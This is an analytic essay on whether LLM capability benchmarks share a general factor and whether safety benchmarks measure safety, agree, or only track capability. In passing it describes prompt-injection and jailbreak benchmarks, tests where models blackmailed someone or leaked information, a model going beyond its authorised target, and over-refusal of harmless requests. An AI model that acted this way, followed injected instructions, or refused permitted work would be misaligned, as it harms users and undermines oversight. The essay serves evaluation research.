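The one-factor and eight-factor results are less contradictory than they seem. Maimon and colleagues included many kinds of task, such as summarising, conversation and social bias, that Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks probably didn't cover. They also chose the number of factors differently, partly by requiring the factors to explain 85 percent of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues' single factor explains 75 percent, so the same rule would probably have required at least one more factor in their data. Rotation can also turn a general factor into several narrower ones, so finding eight skills doesn't rule out a general factor.

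Maimon and colleagues say they don't claim that eight is the one correct number. Language models generated the labels from the tasks with the highest loadings, so a label like "social and ethical judgment" is a hypothesis about what those tasks have in common.

### Six structures compared

Another approach is to write down several possible structures in advance and see which best fits the data. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Cartography* with more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran the same tests on models anyone could submit. They analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks covering instruction-following, mathematics, science, general knowledge and two kinds of reasoning. The full set of questions was too large for the method, so they repeatedly drew random subsets and combined the results.

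| Structure | What it assumes | Misfit to the correlations (lower is better) | Prediction of unseen answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the rest | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single ability explains everything the questions share | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | A general ability influences six narrower ones, which influence the answers | 0.05 | 0.94 |
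| Correlated factors | Six abilities are related, with no general ability above them | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | Each answer depends on a general ability and a separate one specific to the benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the specific abilities may be related | 0.04 | 0.77 |

In the last column, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure because it does well on both measures and is fairly simple. The correlated bifactor structure fits the correlations slightly better but predicts unseen answers much worse, which suggests that it has fitted accidental patterns in the data.

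The table is strong evidence that the six benchmarks are related, but weaker evidence for the bifactor structure in particular, since the hierarchy does almost as well. The two structures have different implications for a benchmark like MATH. In the hierarchy, mathematical ability is a single ability that is partly the product of general ability. In the bifactor structure, the specific factor for MATH is only what remains after removing general ability, so it would be a mistake to read it as "mathematical ability".

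Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random. Some of the more flexible structures still fitted well, which suggests that the benchmarks' names are only a partial guide to which questions belong together. Under all six structures, some pairs of questions were more closely related than the structure could explain. Those pairs may have had a similar format, for instance, or similar wrong answers that the same models tended to choose.

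They then ranked the models by general factor, adjusting for things like how the developers had fine-tuned them. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's own, so the leaderboard was a decent guide to which models were good. It was a poor guide to which model was best, since only one of the models in its top 1 percent stayed there in the new ranking, though about 90 percent of them remained in the top tenth.

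Hardy and colleagues warn that a factor structure that fits the data well doesn't prove that its factors exist. Bifactor models are known to exaggerate general factors in human data, and nobody has established whether they do the same for language models. This leaderboard also included only open models that someone had chosen to submit, so the results may not apply to leading commercial systems.

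### The number of factors depends on the scale

Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the same leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks and found that the general factor can depend on a technical choice. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor that accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared. Fifteen of the 19 tasks loaded most heavily on this factor, which correlated with model size.

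Kearns suspected that the factor was a proxy for model size. He proposed the "structured capabilities model", which changes the ordinary analysis in two ways. It includes the number of parameters as an influence on each capability, and it accounts for scores being unable to go below chance or above 100 percent. Near the ceiling, a large gain in ability produces only a small gain in score. On the curve behind the Epoch index, with a slope of 1, the first unit of capability above a benchmark's difficulty raises the score by 23 points, from 50 to 73 percent, while the third raises it by 7, from 88 to 95. Kearns transformed the scores to undo this compression.

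In the structured capabilities model, the dominant factor split into two large ones, with 41 and 36 percent of the common variance, and a smaller one with 14 percent. In his abstract, Kearns presents this as removing a factor that appeared to be a proxy for model scale. However, he also ran a version that transformed the scores but left out model size, and its three main factors had 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the transformation alone was enough to split the factor. Whether models seem to have one main ability or two can therefore depend on whether a researcher analyses raw percentages or transformed scores.

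Including size may still be worthwhile, because it improved the measures that balance fit against complexity, though not the measures of fit alone. Kearns also hid each task in turn and predicted the scores of the best fifth of models on it from the other tasks. His model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method based on principal components and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The difference between 1.16 and 1.47 isn't statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it comes from one task about working out when someone was free. The evidence is stronger that both methods predicted new scores much better than size did.

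### From a general factor to a general ability

Suppose a school tests children aged five to fifteen in reading, arithmetic and running. Older children do better at all three, so the scores correlate and a factor analysis finds a strong general factor. This doesn't show that reading and running use the same ability. Several properties of language models might play the same role as age.

Model size is the most obvious possible explanation for the correlations between benchmarks. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The average rank correlation between tasks in Kearns's data also happens to be 0.64. When he subtracted the score he would expect from each model's number of parameters, the average correlation dropped to 0.48, so size explains some of the pattern but not all. Hardy and colleagues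 also found a close link between size and the general factor. After they removed the general factor, size was only weakly related to the specific factors, except the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge.

Parameter count is a crude measure of scale, though, because developers can train two models with 7 billion parameters on very different amounts of text. Some of the remaining 0.48 could come from such differences in training.

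The effect of model size on benchmark scores doesn't rule out a general ability. Size might improve each skill separately, or it might increase a general ability that then improves all of them. In both cases, bigger models do better at everything, and the correlations between their scores could vanish among models of the same size. Controlling for size can show that models have something else in common, but it can't show that size works through many separate skills.

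Shared training methods are a second possible explanation for why benchmark scores are correlated. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers optimise them for well-known benchmarks. A company that finds a better way to filter its data, or hires people to write practice problems in several subjects, may raise many scores at once. Hardy and colleagues found that the person or group behind a model accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 4 percent for the model's architecture. They think this reflects differences the leaderboard didn't record, such as in data and tuning methods.

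On the same leaderboard, instruction-tuned models scored much higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark and tended to score lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The MuSR difference was much less consistent, and the study was observational, so instruction tuning may not have caused either one. Still, the general factor reflects the mix of training methods people happened to use.

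Many of the models are also closely related, because anyone can download an open model, adjust it slightly and submit it to a leaderboard as a new entry. If a leaderboard had 1,000 variants of one base model and 1,000 of another that is better at everything, every benchmark would correlate strongly with every other. The sample of 2,000 would make this result look more secure than it is, because there would effectively be only two independent cases. With two cases, any pair of tests on which their scores differ must correlate at either 1 or −1.

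Similarity among models probably doesn't account for the whole general factor. Kearns describes an earlier study in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac started with 3,862 models from the leaderboard and removed ones that seemed redundant, leaving 591. A general factor still explained 66 percent of the variance. Hardy and colleagues found that the link between model size and the general factor remained after they allowed for similarities among models from the same contributor. Neither approach fully solves the problem, because different contributors often start from the same base model.

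The choice of benchmarks also matters. Haznitrama and colleagues chose ten widely regarded as standard measures of "intelligence" and practical capability. If the makers of those tests had similar ideas about intelligence, one would expect a single factor. Even scores on tests with another purpose can follow that factor, as they do on the social-bias benchmark BBQ when poor reasoning lowers them.

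Haznitrama and colleagues built less familiar tests based on ones that neuropsychologists give to patients. In one, a model searches for tokens hidden in boxes while avoiding those it has already ruled out. Across ten models, the average score on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one of the new tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with the standard benchmark average at only 0.09. With at most ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result suggests that the puzzles may measure a separate ability but does not prove it.

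A general factor, like a ranking, only compares models with one another, so it is weak evidence that a model is good at everything. On the easy version of the box-searching test, with the boxes shown only as pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1, while people averaged 0.96. Gemini's results also differed widely across three identical runs.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

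| Rival explanation | Test | Result that would support the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Compare models with the same number of parameters and the same amount of training | The correlations between benchmarks mostly disappear |
| Shared training methods | Train models of one size on deliberately different mixtures of data | Extra training in one subject improves only that subject |
| Related models | Keep one model from each family, or leave out whole families in turn | The general factor weakens or its loadings change a lot |
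| Choice of benchmarks | Have separate teams assemble two sets of tests, then compute a general score from each | The two general scores agree poorly |

Researchers could run the test for related models now, using public data and the records many developers publish of which base model they used. The test for the choice of benchmarks has a precedent in psychology, where work cited by Krakauer found that general factors from independently constructed sets of human tests correlated at more than 0.95. For language models, the two sets would need to differ in format and subject, and be hard enough that the best models don't all score near the maximum. The two teams should also choose their tests before looking at the correlations.

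If the correlations disappeared, that would support the size explanation only weakly, because they would also disappear if there were a general ability that depended entirely on size. The training experiment is more informative because it trains one skill and measures the effect on others. In the school example, a teacher could give half the children extra reading lessons. If their arithmetic improved but their running stayed the same, reading and arithmetic would have something in common, and running would be separate.

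A team could test whether language models have a shared underlying ability by training a few dozen from scratch, all the same size and on the same amount of text. Some would get extra mathematics, some extra code and some extra history, and the team would test every model on all three subjects and on others that none had extra training in. If extra mathematics improved only mathematics, the correlations between benchmark scores on leaderboards would probably come from developers improving many skills at once. If it also improved legal reasoning and planning, that would be evidence of a shared ability, provided the team had checked that the mathematical texts didn't contain legal arguments or plans.

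The results could easily be mixed. Training on extra code might help with mathematics and planning but not with history, which would suggest a few broad abilities instead of one. Training dozens of models is also affordable only if they are small, and skills may be related differently in small models than in large ones.

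## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety, and whether they agree

Models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on others, and they may do well on safety benchmarks for the same reason. If so, a high safety score adds little to what the capability scores already show. Whether tests with the same safety label agree with each other is a separate question.

Whether safety benchmarks measure safety is a separate question from whether they agree. Two truthfulness tests that mostly require general knowledge will probably agree, but neither adds much to a knowledge test. Two tests of resistance to manipulation could both be unrelated to capability and still rank models differently, if one uses threats and the other uses flattery.

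### Safety scores that follow capability

The empirical debate began with *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which takes its title from the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues built a capability score from the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, then compared safety benchmarks with it:

1. They rescaled each capability benchmark's results so that the average was 0 and the variance was 1.
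2. They found the first principal component, which captured 71 percent of the variance.
3. They used each model's value on this component as its capability score. Mixtral 8x22B got 4.85, for example, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters got −7.56.
4. They oriented every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated its rank correlation with the capability score.

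The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly looks a lot like another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
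| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
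| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on around half of safety benchmarks closely follow general capability. That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues count TruthfulQA as one because researchers often use it to study truthfulness and deception, but other evaluators class it as a test of knowledge.

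A benchmark's name is a poor guide to whether its scores rise with capability. In the social-bias benchmark BBQ, some questions are ambiguous and others come with a passage that supplies the answer. Scores on the ambiguous questions correlate with capability at −0.37, and scores on the answerable ones at 0.77. BBQ includes the answerable questions as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that developers such as Google DeepMind have presented those results as evidence of safety.

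The choice of metric can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, and one common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

A model that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement term of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. For a model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, the terms are 0 and 0.24. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one looks better calibrated because its Brier score, the sum of the two terms, is lower. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while performance on a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

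Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A test that marked answers at random would have a correlation near zero with everything. The estimates are also rough. With 26 models, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6.

WMDP is a multiple-choice exam in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, scored so that more correct answers give a lower score. Ren and colleagues are right that it isn't prone to safetywashing, since making a model more capable lowers its score. But this negative correlation doesn't mean WMDP measures something separate from capability, because a model's capability score predicts its WMDP score about as well as it predicts its TruthfulQA score.

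### When capability should make a model safer

Competence prevents some kinds of harm, so scores on a good safety test for those harms should rise with capability. An agent that misreads a file name may delete the wrong file, and a chatbot that doesn't know that two drugs interact can't warn a patient about the interaction.

Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents. Their objection is mostly about incentives. If a problem will shrink anyway as models grow, they think safety researchers should work on something else and companies shouldn't claim the improvement as a safety achievement. This is a good reason not to use TruthfulQA to measure the success of safety research, but a much weaker reason for a hospital to ignore the benchmark. The hospital wants a chatbot that doesn't repeat medical myths, and it doesn't matter to patients whether a safety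 team or a bigger training run produced the improvement.

Capability can also make other harms worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with its much older GPT-2. GPT-5 is more coherent and contains more knowledge, but someone could judge it less safe because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. A model can therefore pose less risk of accidents than its predecessor but more risk of misuse, and no single correlation between "safety" and capability would describe both.

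Checking whether a safety score predicts harm among equally capable models is more informative than checking whether it correlates with capability. Suppose two chatbots have the same capability score, but one gets 90 percent on a truthfulness test and the other gets 60. If checkers find equally many falsehoods in their real conversations, and the same happens with many other such pairs, the truthfulness test adds nothing to the capability score. If the chatbot with the higher truthfulness score consistently makes fewer false statements, the test is useful even if it correlates strongly with capability across all models. Researchers would need records of real use, not just benchmark scores, to make this comparison.

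### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai and colleagues studied agreement between benchmarks as well as capability. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. The open models had between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters.

To decide which benchmarks should agree, the researchers noted how each benchmark's paper described what it measured. They used HELM's own categories where possible for benchmarks in that suite, and grouped the rest by similarity. For example, one paper described a "content safety dataset" and another tested "safety discrimination capabilities", so they put both benchmarks under "safety detection". This produced four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias). Over-refusal means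 declining harmless requests, often because they resemble dangerous ones.

The main analysis left out eight benchmarks. On four, the best model barely beat the median one. On the other four, scores depended too much on the format of the answer. In one of these, the researchers' instructions asked for a single word, but 52 questions needed two words, such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

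Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed, but safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't. Within the refusal, safety detection and bias labels, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. This gap was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones, so older, weaker models don't explain it.

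Agreement among capability benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems that they measure the same specific capability. Except in summarisation, benchmarks with different capability labels correlated as strongly as benchmarks with the same label. Two reasoning tests may therefore agree because of the general factor in capability scores rather than because both measure reasoning.

Desai and colleagues also applied their hidden-answer test, which compares one shared ability with two separate ones, to pairs of benchmarks from a set of 37. They scored the predictions by the chance that a correct answer receives a higher prediction than an incorrect one. Among pairs with the same label, using separate abilities raised this chance by 0.012 for capability benchmarks and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The difference supports the result from the rankings, but both gains are small, perhaps partly because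 an item's difficulty predicts many of the answers regardless of the model's ability.

The largest gain, 0.062, was for pairs that combined a refusal benchmark with an over-refusal benchmark. Their model rankings had an average correlation of −0.42, so models that refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The disagreement here is a sign that the tests work, because researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to detect a fault that refusal benchmarks miss.

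Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, by an average of 0.04. This comparison ignores whether the correlations were positive or negative.

On one bias test, a more knowledgeable model can get a worse safety score. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as education, race and gender, and the test measures the gap between groups in the share of "yes" answers. Suppose 30 percent of the men in the data and 10 percent of the women earn that much. A model that gets every answer right has a gap of 20 points, while one that answers at random has a gap near zero and looks fairer.

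A test's design may matter more than its label. BBQ's gender results correlated far more strongly with its race results than with other benchmarks' gender results. The average difference between such correlations was 0.72.

Desai and colleagues also compared the effects of label and scoring method, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. When they divided scoring methods only into marking by a language model and everything else, scoring method strongly predicted which benchmarks agreed, and a shared label no longer increased agreement. Language models marked all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so the data can't separate the two effects very well. However, the one exception is a multiple-choice test, and its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal tests.

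### Agents that judge and agents that act

All of those benchmarks consist of single exchanges, but an agent can also send emails, delete files or spend money. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks and ran 12 models on four of them. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10. Identical rankings would give 1 and four unrelated ones 0.25 on average, so there was no sign of agreement. But 12 models are too few to rule out modest agreement, and the four benchmarks covered three different risks, so their makers never claimed they would agree.

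Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, extended this check to as many as 22 endpoints, meaning models as companies serve them online. The models came from nine developers, and the audit covered four benchmarks:

- R-Judge shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each record is unsafe.
- InjecAgent puts malicious instructions in the output of an agent's tools and checks whether the agent follows them.
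- AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks that take several steps.
- AgentDojo also tests malicious instructions, in a simulated workplace, but only five models had results.

R-Judge's main metric has a serious weakness. It is called F1 and combines precision (P), the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall (R), the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

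In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 301/571, or 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, though all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Real models that behave very differently can also get nearly the same F1. OpenAI's o3-mini classified 97 percent of the harmless records as harmless and got an F1 of 0.702. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so for only 4 percent, but its F1 also works out at about 0.70 because it flagged nearly all the unsafe records. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama, compared with 0.5 for the program that always answers "unsafe".

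Eighteen models had results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Four of them illustrate how much the order can change (higher is safer in every column):

| Model | Harmless records recognised (R-Judge) | Resistance to malicious instructions (InjecAgent) | Avoidance of harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
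| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models, possibly because it wasn't good enough to complete the tasks. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. A developer who relied on that score alone would choose a model that is easy to hijack.

Wang and colleagues also nearly reported a trade-off that disappeared when more models were included. The correlation between recognising harmless records and avoiding harmful tasks was −0.64 among the first seven models, but 0.02 among all 18. About a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 have a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so the 12-model study could easily have found a spurious correlation too.

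AgentHarm did agree with one other test, in which Wang and colleagues gave the models forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT dataset, wrapped in three published jailbreaks. After removing the part of each ranking that the models' MMLU and GPQA scores could predict, they found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, with a 95 percent interval from 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled the developers. AgentHarm scores barely correlated with refusing harmless requests, so the agreement probably doesn't come from some models refusing everything.

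The correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests, but not that either measures safety in general, since R-Judge and InjecAgent showed no clear relation to jailbreak resistance. The correlation also depends on which models could complete AgentHarm's procedure. If the two models without results had both scored 0.90, it would drop to 0.46 and the interval would include zero. Wang and colleagues planned parts of the study after seeing earlier results, and they describe all of it as exploratory.

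There is some evidence that capability doesn't determine safety. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, some highly capable models almost always did so and others never did. Among the first 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with good behaviour in these scenarios. Among 40 models the correlation was −0.16, though the change could be due to chance. The correlation between safety and capability may therefore depend on the models in the sample as well as on the test.

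### Why safety tests disagree

Poor tests are a possible explanation, and some of these tests have clear faults. InjecAgent's usual score, for instance, leaves out responses that the scoring program can't read. Llama 3.1 8B gave readable responses to only 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack in 32 percent of those. Its score would be 74 percent if every unreadable response counted as safe, and 12 percent if every one counted as a successful attack.

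Too few questions can't explain the disagreement between the agent tests, however. Random error reduces a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Wang and colleagues estimated reliability by splitting each test in half and comparing the halves. They got 0.99 for recognising harmless records on R-Judge and 0.96 for AgentHarm. At these reliabilities, two tests of exactly the same thing should correlate at about 0.97, but these two correlated at 0.02. High reliability doesn't rule out a scoring rule that consistently favours the wrong models, because it would favour them in both halves. Researchers can check for this by correcting the tests' known faults and comparing the rankings again. If faulty tests caused the disagreement, the corrected rankings should agree better.

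A safety concept may instead have several independent parts. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to check newborns. It adds up scores for five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, that don't need to correlate with one another. A disagreement between the heart-rate and breathing measurements wouldn't make either one invalid.

The labels in the 56-benchmark study are broad enough for this to matter. "Privacy" covers a test of whether models agree with people about which information is sensitive, and a test of whether they reveal email addresses. "Unsafe behaviour" covers both knowledge about weapons and sycophancy. The agent benchmarks differ even more clearly in what they test, and the clearest agreement in that audit was between two tests of the same behaviour, complying with harmful requests. For agents, the best explanation seems to me to be that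 safety has independent parts.

The breadth of the label "safety" is a weaker explanation for disagreement among tests of refusal, which are more alike and still often disagree. To check whether it applies to them, separate teams could write tests of one narrow behaviour, such as refusing to help with phishing emails, each using both multiple-choice and free-response questions. If the tests agreed across formats, the broad label would be the likely source of the disagreement, but if they agreed only within a format, the likely source would be the difference in format.

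Benchmark makers may also disagree about how a model should behave. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, argue that such tests are normative because they depend on a judgement about what is harmful or acceptable. Two bias benchmarks in the 56-benchmark study rest on different judgements. Discrim-Eval treats differences between groups in decisions such as loans as a sign of discrimination, while a benchmark of "difference awareness" gives credit for treating groups differently when the context calls for it. A model that ignored group membership completely would do well on the first and badly on the second, even if neither test was flawed.

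We can't learn much about the actual correlations from that pair, though. The appendix to Desai and colleagues' study lists an instruction for the difference-awareness test that tells models to disregard all protected characteristics. If they used it, they asked models not to do what the test rewards.

People can also agree on which behaviours are bad but disagree on how much each one matters. Suppose model A refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests and answers 60 percent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 80 percent and answers 95 percent. If the two rates are averaged with equal weights, B leads by 87.5 to 77.5. If the rate for dangerous requests counts four times as much as the rate for harmless ones, A leads by 88 to 83.

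Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse each kind of request by that kind's share of real queries. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse about 5 percent of hateful requests and 15 percent of sexual ones. Sexual requests were about 40 times as common, so the formula gives about 7 unrefused hateful requests and 900 unrefused sexual ones per 100,000 queries. (The paper prints 120 for the sexual ones, which doesn't follow from its formula.) An evaluator who cares mainly about the severity of each harm could reasonably reject these weights. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

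It's plausible that such differences cause some of the disagreement among safety benchmarks, but neither the 56-benchmark study nor the agent audit tested this. Researchers could test it by marking the same answers under different rules. They might take 1,000 replies to risky requests from each of 50 models and have trained markers judge all of them under each benchmark's definition of acceptable behaviour. If the models' ranking changed a lot between definitions, differing views of acceptable behaviour would explain at least part of the disagreement. If the ranking stayed the same, the cause would more likely be the questions or the scoring programs. Even then, those views could matter, because they also influence which questions a benchmark's makers choose.

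## What a capability score and a clean safety test can each establish

Even if a safety test defines harm clearly and scores answers fairly, a good result means only that the model did nothing harmful during the test. A program that has been checked and works shows that the model can write that program under those conditions, but a model that refuses 300 dangerous requests might still give a harmful answer to the next one.

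A verified success sets a lower bound on what a system can do. Better prompts or tools might bring out more, and later failures don't lower that bound. But the check has to establish what the system did. When GPT-5.2 passed a programming task because it remembered a detail from a later release of the software, the pass was evidence of its memory and only weak evidence of its skill at repairing code. One success also gives little information about how often the system succeeds. A model that succeeds once in 300 independent attempts could have a true success rate as low as about 0.02 percent.

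The same difference between success and absence exists within both capability and safety testing:

| | The behaviour occurred | The behaviour did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The model can write a working attack on this network | The model did not write one, but might with better tools or more attempts |
| Safety test | Testers can talk the model into a dangerous answer | The model refused everything these testers tried |

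Whether a model can help with a cyberattack is a question about capability, but a regulator who wants to know that it can't needs the evidence in the right-hand column. The answer depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a system's best performance, because a poor test harness can make a dangerous model look harmless.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use. If the trials are independent and representative of real use, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1 percent, 300 trials would all go well about 4.9 percent of the time. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have a 5 percent chance:

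upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a safety test finds no failures in 300 trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't exclude a rate of about 1 percent, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses. That might be tolerable if a failure is a rude reply, but terrible if it is useful help with a weapon. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses would take about three million clean trials.

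OpenAI reported a clean result of this kind when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The test checked whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48 percent of cases, and Astra did so in 0 percent. How high Astra's true rate could still be depends on the number of cases. With 30 independent cases the upper bound would be about 10 percent, and with 3,000 it would be 0.1 percent. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to acknowledge that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

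### Trials that are not a fair sample

The calculation fails if the trials are too similar. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that benchmark makers often write many prompts from a few templates, and that a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse its near copies. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to roughly 3 percent.

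Evaluators also have to say what they are counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful answers on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 answers, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. Readers therefore can't work out the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience than the share of prompts that produced one.

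Unrepresentative trials are a bigger problem, because adding more of them doesn't help. Suppose a city tests its housing-benefit chatbot only on questions in English. One claimant in 20 writes in another language, and the chatbot gives a fifth of those claimants dangerous advice. Its overall failure rate is 1 percent, or 10,000 failures in a million uses, yet it could complete 300,000 English trials without a failure.

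Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other but about 0.06 against the real queries, so the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, which is what their makers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

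Attackers pose a different problem because they don't choose prompts at random. A skilled red-teamer bases each prompt on the last answer, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. If 300 prompts all come from one unsuccessful campaign, n is 1 and the upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is 95 percent. The next attacker may also be more patient, or know a technique published after the test. We might still learn more from one determined campaign by experts than from 300 routine questions, but the zero-failure formula can't show this.

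### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur's paper, a single-author preprint from July 2026, offers a more general formula. It compares two hypotheses, a higher failure rate p_u and a lower, acceptable rate p_s. After n clean trials, the evaluator multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

Λ = ((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))^n

On a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a clean result gives a Λ of 0.07 if the two rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent. Someone who started out thinking the rates equally likely would then lower the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44 percent, because a clean result is less surprising when the harm is rarer.

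The table gives the number of clean trials Kaur's formula requires when the acceptable rate is half the higher one.

| Effect on the odds of the higher rate | Higher rate 1% | Higher rate 0.1% | Higher rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Cuts them to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cuts them to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, the evaluator should want the amount of evidence in the last row.

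Kaur uses these figures to defend safety benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. A few hundred prompts can provide evidence about harms as common as 1 in 100. The eight evaluation suites in the paper have at most 2,100 prompts each, which is enough for some claims about common harms but far too few for rare, catastrophic ones. The defence holds only if trials are roughly independent and the scoring rule is fixed. Any conclusion about real use also needs a link between the test prompts and what users ask.

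I think the defence is right but covers less than it may seem. In the most favourable column, the "acceptable" rate is 0.5 percent, or 5,000 failures in a million uses, so the defence applies to harms that people can tolerate fairly often. Kaur also argues that, for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, this holds above a rate of about 0.13 percent. But above about 0.27 percent, as Kaur notes, a single failure also favours the lower rate. A model with a 1 percent failure rate should fail about five times in 520 trials, so one failure is better than expected. A clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only between those two rates.

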